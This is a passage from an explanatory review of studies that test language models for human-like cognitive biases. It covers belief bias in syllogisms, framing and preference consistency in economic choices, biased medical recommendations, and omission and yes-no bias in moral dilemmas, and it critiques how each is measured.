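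Unmentioned causes could explain the first bias, but they would have to be common. If the stated causes had strengths of 0.8, as in the lawn example, the background rate would have to be about 0.55 to reduce the difference to 0.1. If people also thought the stated causes were weak, with strengths of 0.4, a rate of 0.3 would be enough. That rate could be realistic for a story about the economy, where almost anything can have several causes. The difference would shrink further if answers were pulled towards the middle of the scale, as in the Bayesian sampler.

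Neither explanation works for Markov violations, because a background cause of the effect doesn't link the two stated causes. An unmentioned cause of *both*, such as a boom that changes interest rates and wages together, would link them. Dettki and colleagues say that the task presents the causes as independent. But the phrase "can independently bring about" in their example prompt describes how the causes produce the effect rather than whether they tend to occur together. A sensible reader could miss the intended meaning, so some of these human errors may also come from the wording.

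Dettki and colleagues then changed the prompts in two ways. They replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings, and they added irrelevant text, either mock Latin or sentences from another story. With irrelevant text, many models explained away less and made more Markov violations, though still fewer than the students had made on prompts without it. A single noisy-OR also fit the models' answers less well, especially when the names were random strings.

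Asking the models to reason step by step before answering largely restored explaining away and made many models' answers more stable across the different versions. It also brought the models that had agreed least with the students closer to the students' answers, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85. It had a mixed effect on how strictly the models stuck to the stated causes, and some of the strictest became slightly less strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. No students saw the random strings or the irrelevant text, so the study can't show whether people would have been distracted more or less than the models.

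The prompts also didn't tell anyone whether to consider unmentioned causes, which Dettki and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the difference between people and models. An evaluator could test this by telling half the participants, human and machine, that unmentioned causes never produce the effect, and the other half that they produce it 20% of the time. If the students in the first group explained away about as much as the models did, their weak explaining away in the original experiment would look more like the result of a reasonable assumption than a bias. A model that gave the same answers in both groups would be ignoring information it should use.

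## Testing whether prior belief distorts logical inference

Readers of a story about the economy are entitled to use what they know about economies, but a test of logic asks them to set their knowledge aside. Validity depends only on whether the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, not on whether any of them really is true, as two examples from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) show:

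- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid, because if all mammals walked, whales would too. The argument about roses is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. The same reasoning would prove that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

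Arguments of this kind, with two premises and a conclusion, are syllogisms. Someone who rejects the one about whales and accepts the one about roses is probably judging whether the conclusions are believable rather than whether they follow from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. They use the broader term "content effect" for any influence of subject matter on logical reasoning.

### Four acceptance rates

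To separate the effects of logic and belief, an experimenter needs valid and invalid arguments, some of each with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) report three experiments with this design in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives a set of results for how often people accepted each kind of argument as valid.

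| | Believable | Unbelievable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% | 69% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| Average | 92% | 27% | |

Sensitivity to logic is the difference between the row averages, 69 − 50 = 19 points. Sensitivity to belief is the difference between the column averages, 92 − 27 = 65 points. A perfect reasoner would score 100 for logic and 0 for belief, and someone who judged only by whether the conclusion was believable would score the reverse. Someone who accepted everything would score 0 on both, so a habit of saying "valid" doesn't count as belief bias. Averaged over all three experiments, people were more logical than in this table, scoring about 32 points for logic and 47 for belief.

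Belief also had a larger effect on invalid arguments, changing acceptance by 84 percentage points, compared with 46 for valid ones. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations. The first is that people accept a believable conclusion without examining the argument, and start reasoning only when the conclusion is unbelievable. This fits the finding that people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether the argument was valid or invalid. The second is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. They might then rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, but that wouldn't explain the 46-point difference for valid arguments.

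Evans and colleagues found a substantial belief bias even after controlling for misread premises, as did Barston in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*. Some critics thought such misreading explained the bias. For example, someone who takes "all flowers need water" to mean that everything that needs water is a flower can validly conclude that roses are flowers, because roses need water.

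In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit raised a more technical objection to the comparison between 84 and 46. They argued that believable conclusions make people readier to say "valid", not worse at reasoning. Suppose a reasoner gets an impression of how strong each argument is and accepts those above some threshold. With a high threshold, they might accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. With a lower threshold for believable conclusions, they could accept 98% and 84%. The gap would shrink from 34 points to 14, even though they could still tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally well. An evaluator can check for a shift in threshold by asking for confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no answers.

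### Cards, drinkers and familiar rules

Content also affects Wason's selection task, a card puzzle in which people test whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4, but the correct choice is A and 7. Turning over the 4 is useless because the rule doesn't say that even numbers must have vowels behind them. People seem to confuse the rule with its converse ("if even, then vowel") and to overlook its contrapositive ("if odd, then no vowel"), which does follow from it.

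In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the card task with familiar content. Each card stands for a person, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16" than solve the abstract version, although the logical structure is the same. Even academic mathematicians get the abstract version right less than half the time.

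Psychologists disagree about why social rules help. Some credit an evolved ability to reason about social exchange, while others credit general schemas for permission and obligation that people learn from experience. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough, because people have done badly with some other plausible rules. The task also differs slightly between the two versions. With letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar they look for someone breaking it. A 16-year-old drinking beer breaks the drinking-age rule without making it false. Part of the improvement may come from a clearer question.

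### The first generation of comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models newly written versions of three tasks. They mainly tested Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, all long since replaced.

In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both did well, and believability had no significant effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. People, GPT-3.5 and the two larger versions of PaLM 2 also showed the pattern in Evans and colleagues' results, in which logic affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smallest PaLM 2 based their answers mostly on content.

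Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models, even after controlling for believability and validity, but the reported statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.26. The models were also less confident on syllogisms that people took longer to answer.

The models resembled people less on the card task. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six, and people overall did not do significantly better. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models generally did better than people and also did better when the rules were realistic, though for two models this advantage was only marginally significant. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, like A and 4, while models more often made the mistake of picking a card the rule doesn't apply to, like K.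 This difference partly depended on how Lampinen and colleagues converted the models' probabilities into answers. With another scoring method, some models' errors were more like people's.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models' content effects may come from copying faulty inferences in human writing. Or the models may have learned to expect believable conclusions because this helped them predict text that was mostly believable, much as it helps people in everyday life. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. But they showed that a strong model could reach fairly high accuracy on the abstract card problems when its prompt demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, so the bias was not fixed.

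### Fourteen models in late 2025

In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues published a test of 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 in ordinary words, then made three variants of each, one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Six models got more than 95% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 99.6%, and Llama 3.2 1B was barely above chance with 51.9%.

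The researchers measured belief bias as accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap, and the average gap was 10.8 points. However, most of that average probably has nothing to do with belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made most of the agreeing problems invalid (64 of 82) and most of the conflicting ones valid (58 of 78). A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which this measure would count as a belief bias of 52 points.

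The last column below estimates the gap each model would show if believability did not affect its answers, based on its overall acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported gap | Expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2 |
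| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B rejected about nine arguments in ten, which accounts for nearly all of the gap that makes it look like the most biased model. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments of every kind. After adjusting for that, it leaned towards believable conclusions by about 11 points, although its unadjusted results suggest the opposite. Across all 14 models, the gap left after adjusting for acceptance rates averages about 4 points. Some of that may be caution about nonsense words, which this measure can't separate from disbelief.

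Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models excel at logic but struggle to judge plausibility, because the models' answers matched the plausibility labels only about 52% of the time. But the prompt asked about validity. A model that judged validity perfectly would match the plausibility labels on 82 of the 160 problems, or 51%, so a score of about 52% is expected from a model that reasons well.

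The best-supported finding is that the strongest models made almost no errors on either kind of problem, so belief bias can have had little effect on their answers to short syllogisms. No people took this test, but the participants in the 1983 study would probably have made more errors.

### Reasoning about obligations

Since people find the card task easier with social rules, models might also reason better about what someone must or may do. In October 2025, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues) tested this on five models from 2024 and found no general advantage. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 78% of two-premise arguments about obligations right, compared with 63% of similar ones about what is known or possible. On one-premise inferences, it did worse with obligations (84%) than with knowledge (94%).

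The content of the premises affected accuracy. One premise that conflicts with common sense is "It is not obligatory to care for your children", which implies that not caring for them is permitted. The table gives accuracy on one-premise inferences about obligations.

| Model | Fits common sense | Nonsense words | Conflicts with common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 87.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
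| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| Phi-4 | 88.0% | 84.1% | 75.9% |

Ozeki and colleagues report that Phi-4 was an exception, doing best when the content conflicted with common sense. This appears to be a copying error, because Phi-4's scores correspond to whole numbers of problems and add up to its overall score only if the first and last figures are swapped, so they are swapped here. With that correction, all five models show the effect. It is largest for GPT-4o, the most accurate model on this task, though reasons other than poor logic may make a model less likely to endorse a sentence about neglecting children. On two-premise arguments the effect was smaller, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite effect.

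Not every answer this test scores as an error is clearly wrong. According to the answer key, "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this inference on the grounds that having a choice means the thing is optional, and many people would agree. The wording "You are allowed to" would have tested the same inference without that ambiguity.

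### Handing the logic to a theorem prover

SemEval, a regular series of competitions in language processing, held a contest on belief bias in early 2026. Entrants built systems to judge the validity of syllogisms in English and 11 other languages, and the ranking rewarded both high accuracy and a low content effect.

A language model can leave the logic to another program. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to translate each sentence into a logical formula. They then gave the formulas to Prover9, a program that searches for a proof of the conclusion. Prover9 treats "rose" as a symbol with no meaning, so beliefs about roses can't affect its search. The researchers compared this arrangement with two others on 500 practice problems.

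| Who translates | Who judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Qwen3 4B | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Prover9 | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The model translated well but reasoned badly from its own translations. Translation alone didn't remove the content effect, perhaps because the formulas still contained ordinary words such as "computer".

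The system with Prover9 made 21 errors on the practice problems, but Kartáč and colleagues attribute only two to bad translations. Ten came from mistakes in the answer key. One problem said that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal. It follows that every bird is flightless, but the key listed that conclusion as invalid. The other nine errors came from differences between Aristotle's logic, which the contest used, and modern logic. The organisers seem to have corrected the key for the final test, where four of the system's ten errors were clearly its own.

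Other entrants also moved all or part of the logic outside the language model. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduces every argument to a standard form and applies fixed rules. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) combines a formal solver with five classifiers built from two Llama 4 models and Qwen3-32B.

The ranking itself says little about which systems were biased. The contest's score is

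accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

and the English test had only 191 problems, or about 48 of each of the four kinds. A system with a single mistake would have a content effect of about 1, and its score would fall from 100 to 58. Kartáč and colleagues simulated systems with no bias at all and found that only four of the English entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. Their own system came 19th of 35 with 95.3% accuracy and a content effect of 3.2, which is about what an unbiased system of that accuracy would get.

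The contest's measure also shares a fault with Poddar and colleagues' gap. Half of it compares accuracy on valid arguments with accuracy on invalid ones, so a system that always answers "invalid" would have a content effect of 50 without any belief bias. Both indices from Evans and colleagues' design would be 0 for that system.

Poddar, Ozeki, Kartáč and their colleagues asked only models released before 2026 to judge validity, so their results don't show whether any 2026 model still has belief bias, and they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Several 2025 models scored nearly perfectly, so stronger successors are unlikely to show a large effect on short English syllogisms. They could still show one on longer arguments or arguments with more objectionable conclusions.

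### When the premises are doubtful

Outside a logic test, someone who hears a valid argument for a ridiculous conclusion usually shouldn't accept the conclusion. A valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as its premises all being true. For example, "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" together imply "whales walk." If a reader gives "whales walk" a 1% chance, the chance that both premises are true can't be more than 1%. Since whales certainly are mammals, the reader should reject the claim that all mammals walk. This is a good use of prior belief, but it would be a mistake to say that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

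Similarly, someone who says yes to "so are roses flowers?" gives a true answer, even though the argument is bad. Whether a reply is an error therefore depends on which question the person or model was answering, and the wording may not make clear which one was meant. Poddar and colleagues' prompt defined a "correct" syllogism as one whose conclusion follows from its premises, but in ordinary speech people don't normally call an argument correct if it concludes that whales walk.

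An explicit instruction to assume the premises removes most of this ambiguity. Evans and colleagues found in the 1990s that people showed less belief bias when given fuller instructions to reason logically. Lampinen and colleagues report that removing the instructions that preceded the question made little difference to the older models' overall results, which suggests that those models' errors were not mainly due to how they interpreted the task.

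An evaluator can measure how much the instruction matters by testing both versions. Suppose a model accepts the whale argument in 50 of 100 runs when asked whether it is a good argument, and in 98 when told to assume the premises and say whether the conclusion must then be true. This would show that the model can follow the logic and had rejected the argument mostly because of a false premise. If it accepted the argument in only 55 runs even with the instruction, belief bias would be a much better explanation. The rose argument also needs to be tested both ways, because a model that simply becomes more agreeable after the instruction would accept that argument more often too.

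The instruction also makes the test measure whether a model can suspend its beliefs, which a lawyer exploring the other side's case may need it to do. The test then doesn't show how the model will respond when a user unknowingly starts from a false premise, such as that all mammals walk. The best reply to that user would be that the conclusion follows but the premise is false.

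## Testing choices about money, treatment and moral dilemmas

The validity of a logical argument doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but someone choosing between a guaranteed 500 and a 50% chance of 1,000 can reasonably pick either, depending on how much they dislike risk. An evaluator therefore has to look for contradictions across several choices.

### The same money described in two ways

Kahneman and Tversky published the best-known example in 1979. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

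| Starting gift | Total with the safe option | Total with the gamble | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 | Safe option (84%) |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 | Gamble (69%) |

The totals are identical, yet most people in the first group chose the safe option and most in the second chose the gamble. If the same people had answered both questions in these proportions, at least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) would have switched.

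Switching violates expected utility if only the total matters. Someone who takes the safe option values 1,500 more than the average of their values for 1,000 and 2,000. Someone who gambles values it less, so no single set of values fits both choices.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, which proposes that people value gains and losses from a starting point and that each further unit matters less, a pattern known as diminishing sensitivity. A second 500 therefore matters less than the first, whether it is gained or lost. This makes the sure option attractive when people stand to gain and the gamble attractive when they stand to lose.

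Someone who dislikes the experience of losing, apart from having less money afterwards, could switch answers without contradicting themselves. An evaluator can check for this by showing people the totals and asking whether they want to change an answer. A language model's switch is also hard to interpret because the model receives no money either way. When it is asked which option it prefers, its answer may be a prediction of what a typical person would choose, and switching would then make that prediction accurate.

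### Testing many choices at once

A revealed-preference test checks whether the preferences implied by someone's purchases contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on each of two days, and prices change overnight.

| | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 |

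On day 1 the shopper could have had the day 2 basket and kept 20 points, so they apparently preferred the basket they bought. Their day 2 choice showed the opposite preference in the same way. Economists usually score such a shopper by how far the budget would have to shrink before the contradiction disappears. With 80 points a day, neither choice would mean passing up a cheaper basket, so the score is 0.80. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

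The test assumes that the shopper has no good reason to treat the choices differently. *For Love or Reward?*, an experiment on giving to parents and to strangers, found only small contradictions when the researchers treated the two kinds of gift as separate goods. Pooling the gifts produced much more severe contradictions, because people cared who got the money.

In an early application of this method to language models, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 25 such budgets. Depending on the set, the two goods were payoffs from a risky investment, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 Americans. Almost all simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves, so the budgets were varied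 enough to expose inconsistency.

| Average score | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prices reworded | GPT-3.5 Turbo, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model scored higher than people when the original instructions stated prices as "1 point = X units". Rewording these as "Y points = 1 unit" left every budget the same, but the model's scores fell sharply and people's scores fell by less.

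A high score doesn't require much thought, since a shopper who always spends half their points on each good scores 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo did somewhat more than that, because the preferences Chen and colleagues estimated imply that it moved points towards whichever good was cheaper. They suggest the drop occurred because common phrases such as "50-50 split" and "all or nothing" pulled the model towards the middle or the ends of the budget. But a model that always split its points equally, or always spent everything on the first good, would also score 1, so the contradictions must come from something less regular, such as mixing these habits or misreading prices. In the sharing task with reworded prices, the model tended to buy more of whatever cost more, as it would if it misread a price as its inverse.

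### Beliefs and preferences in twelve models

In January 2026, Bini, Cong and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one. All twelve came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

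Each model answered sixteen classic questions 100 times. Six were about preferences (what to choose) and ten were about beliefs (what is probable or true). Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither. For questions with two parts, such as Kahneman and Tversky's pair, they put both parts in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately.

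The table shows how often the four large models gave the human-like answer to the preference questions.

| Human-like pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe with gains but gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refusing an even bet to win slightly more than one could lose | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Taking a long shot to win a prize but paying to avoid an equally unlikely loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
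| Judging a saving by the price of one item instead of by total wealth | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding bets whose odds are unknown | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Being impatient about today but patient about next month | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

All four models preferred known odds to unknown ones, but their other choices mostly differed. Llama 3 70B made the consistent choice in Kahneman and Tversky's pair every time, while the other three switched every time. None showed the human pattern in the third row.

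The models did much better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. All four avoided the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy in every run.

Comparing models within each family, Bini and colleagues found that progress had opposite effects on the two kinds of question.

| Change in the share of answers, in percentage points | Older to newer model | Smaller to larger model |
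|---|---|---|
| Preference questions: rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preference questions: human-like | +27 | +22 (could be chance) |
| Belief questions: rational | +41 | +24 |
| Belief questions: human-like | −33 | −16 |

Most of Claude 2's answers were human-like on only one preference question, compared with three for Claude 3 Haiku and four for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

These averages come from few questions. In the table of preference questions, 20 of the 24 entries are 0% or 100%, so repeating each question 100 times added little. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by building a program to generate 30,000 tests for 30 biases.

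The comparison by size is also uncertain. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. GPT-4o also came out later and scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test.

Bini and colleagues defined rational answers more narrowly than expected utility theory does. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions, they classed someone who gambles both times as neither rational nor human-like, but the theory allows this for a person who enjoys risk. None of the four large models answered that way. If they scored the lottery question similarly, though, some of the answers they classed as neither may have been consistent with the theory.

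### Why beliefs and preferences might diverge

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models may get belief questions right because more data and computation help them learn statistical facts. They also conjecture that the models' preferences may become more human because developers train them on people's ratings of the models' answers.

Memorising textbooks could also produce both trends. Textbooks give the correct answer to a belief question, but for a preference question they mostly report what people chose. A model that remembered more of them would therefore look more rational on beliefs and more like people on preferences. This explanation is hard to rule out with the sixteen questions, because they all come from published work or follow it closely.

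Two further experiments used less familiar material. In the first, six models saw a chart of 40 numbers and forecast the next ones. Each number equalled a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.4 and the last number was 50, the best forecast for the next is 20, but someone who expects too much of the last number to carry over might say 35. People typically make this mistake, and the smaller models did too. The larger models forecast as if the fraction were close to its true value. Because the series were newly generated, the models couldn't recite memorized answers, which supports the claim that larger models had better beliefs.

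However, the larger models also overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them the exact form of the process made even their one-step forecasts more biased, although the same information hadn't affected people in the original experiment.

In the second experiment, the models looked at price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. Earlier research had found that people's investments depend on how visually striking a stock's good and bad days are. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended on this more strongly than smaller ones, as people do. But in their regression, the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in stocks with striking gains, and the larger ones showed a weaker form of the same tendency. The coefficient rose from −0.030 to −0.008 for Gemini and from −0.011 to −0.002 for GPT. Only Claude 3 Opus, with a coefficient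 of 0.017, invested more in stocks with striking gains, as people do.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by adding a sentence that told each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, though the gain for beliefs could be due to chance. Telling the models to think like ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers for preferences by 3.9 points.

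More detailed help did not make the model's answers more rational. On the three questions about prospect theory, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the "rational investor" sentence. The share of rational answers fell by about 10 points, which could be due to chance. When they instead added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid those mistakes, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by 20. They attribute this to information overload, but the detailed description of what people choose may also have made those choices more likely, despite the warning. An evaluator could test these explanations by replacing the summary with an equally long text about something else.

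### Neglecting base rates

One belief question tested for base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its details while ignoring how common each possibility is. In the cab problem, for example, most people ignore the small share of blue cabs.

This error does the most harm in medical screening. Suppose a test detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 1,000 people who take the test.

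| Share who have the disease | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Chance that a positive person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Someone who ignores the base rate gives the same answer, perhaps 90%, in both rows. An evaluator should ask about two populations, because a model that always answers 69% would score perfectly if tested only on the second row.

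Bini and colleagues based their question on a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. People read a description of someone drawn from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or from one with the numbers reversed, and estimated the chance that the person was an engineer. When the description fitted both professions equally well, the answers should have been 70% and 30%, but people given either version said about 50%. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered the new question rationally in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus never did. Ten of its answers were human-like, and the other 90 were wrong in some other way.

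### Medical recommendations

Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested whether biases like these affect GPT-4's medical advice. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes their study, published in *NEJM AI*. For each of ten biases, Wang and Redelmeier wrote two versions of a short clinical case, with the same clinical facts in both. GPT-4 answered both versions of every case as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

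GPT-4 was biased in nine of the ten cases. The largest effects included these:

| What changed | GPT-4's response | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer surgery described by survival or by death rates | Recommends surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Case opens with coughing up blood or with a history of lung disease | Considers a blood clot in the lung | 100% | 26% |
| Patient did badly or did well | Calls the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |

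In the first row, wording changed the recommendation rate by 63 percentage points, compared with 34 points for doctors in earlier studies of a similar choice. A 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate describe the same outcome, so no attitude to risk can justify the gap. The comparison with doctors is less exact because they answered different questions at a different time. Using 500 invented clinicians doesn't make the result more general, because their characteristics had no significant effect on the biases.

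The other two rows are slightly more open to dispute. A clot in the lung is dangerous enough to consider whichever fact comes first, although a doctor who mentions coughing blood first may be signalling that it is the main problem. A bad outcome can be weak evidence that someone chose badly, but it can't justify a change from 0% to 85%.

The exception was base-rate neglect. GPT-4 calculated the chance of disease correctly about 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare, whereas doctors do badly on such problems.

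This difference may depend on whether the model can calculate the answer. The screening problem supplies the numbers for Bayes' rule, while there is no formula for making a diagnosis from a description. Bini and colleagues' division between rational beliefs and human-like preferences seems to fit less well, because whether a patient might have a clot is a question of belief, and GPT-4's answer depended heavily on the order of the facts.

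Wang and Redelmeier suggest that the biases come from human writing, including the medical literature. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they also tested, showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case. In another case, pressure to order a test made Gemini less likely to order it, while doctors tend to give in. Both models are old, and a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

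### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

Rationality is harder to test with moral questions, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) looked for two biases that might be detectable even without an agreed answer. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would do more good. A yes–no bias is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no", whatever the question.

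If a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", it may favour keeping quiet or just favour the word "no". The evaluator also asks the reverse question to separate these explanations. In this invented example, the last column combines the "yes" answers to the first question with the "no" answers to the second.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Advice to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I report my colleague? | 30% | 70% | 30% |
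| Should I keep quiet about my colleague? | 40% | 60% | 60% |

On average, the model advises reporting 45% of the time, a slight bias towards inaction. Changing the question shifts its advice by 30 percentage points, a much larger bias towards "no".

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting broke a moral rule. On nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than people.

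The second study reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 more people. The third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared again in the models. On the Reddit conflicts, according to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

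In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause of these biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on psychological experiments. They conclude that training a model to behave as companies and users want can itself cause these biases. Their evidence about training is stronger than that of Bini and colleagues because it compares versions of the same model. However, pretrained models follow questions badly, so the pretrained version may have shown no bias only because it answered at random.

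The result also complicates Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback makes preferences more human, because the additional training took a model past the human level of omission bias and gave it a habit that people barely have. The result fits better with Binz and colleagues' finding that finished models predict people slightly worse than pretrained ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and also found that updating a model didn't reliably bring its judgments closer to people's.

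Researchers disagree about what the tilt towards "no" means. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that it comes from how the prompt presents the answers, not from a shift in moral judgment. In a typical prompt, "no" is a verdict, a word and the last option listed, so a model might favour it for any of these reasons. Evaluators can separate these reasons by listing "no" first and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. But labels can also affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and they reject earlier conclusions about models' moral views for this reason. Evaluators therefore have to swap the labels too, as Hou and colleagues did with their bets.

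Someone who wants advice about a colleague gets contradictory answers whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters to anyone who wants to know what the model values or how to fix the bias. Averaging over both orders will remove a bias caused by order, but not a real reluctance to approve of anything.

Omission bias is harder to call an error. People who think only consequences count see no difference between causing a harm and allowing it, but many philosophers think there is one, and that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. *OMIT the Action*, a paper from October 2026, aims to measure omission bias independently of framing while allowing for this disagreement. A tilt towards "no" is an error under any moral theory, because reporting the colleague and keeping quiet can't both be right.

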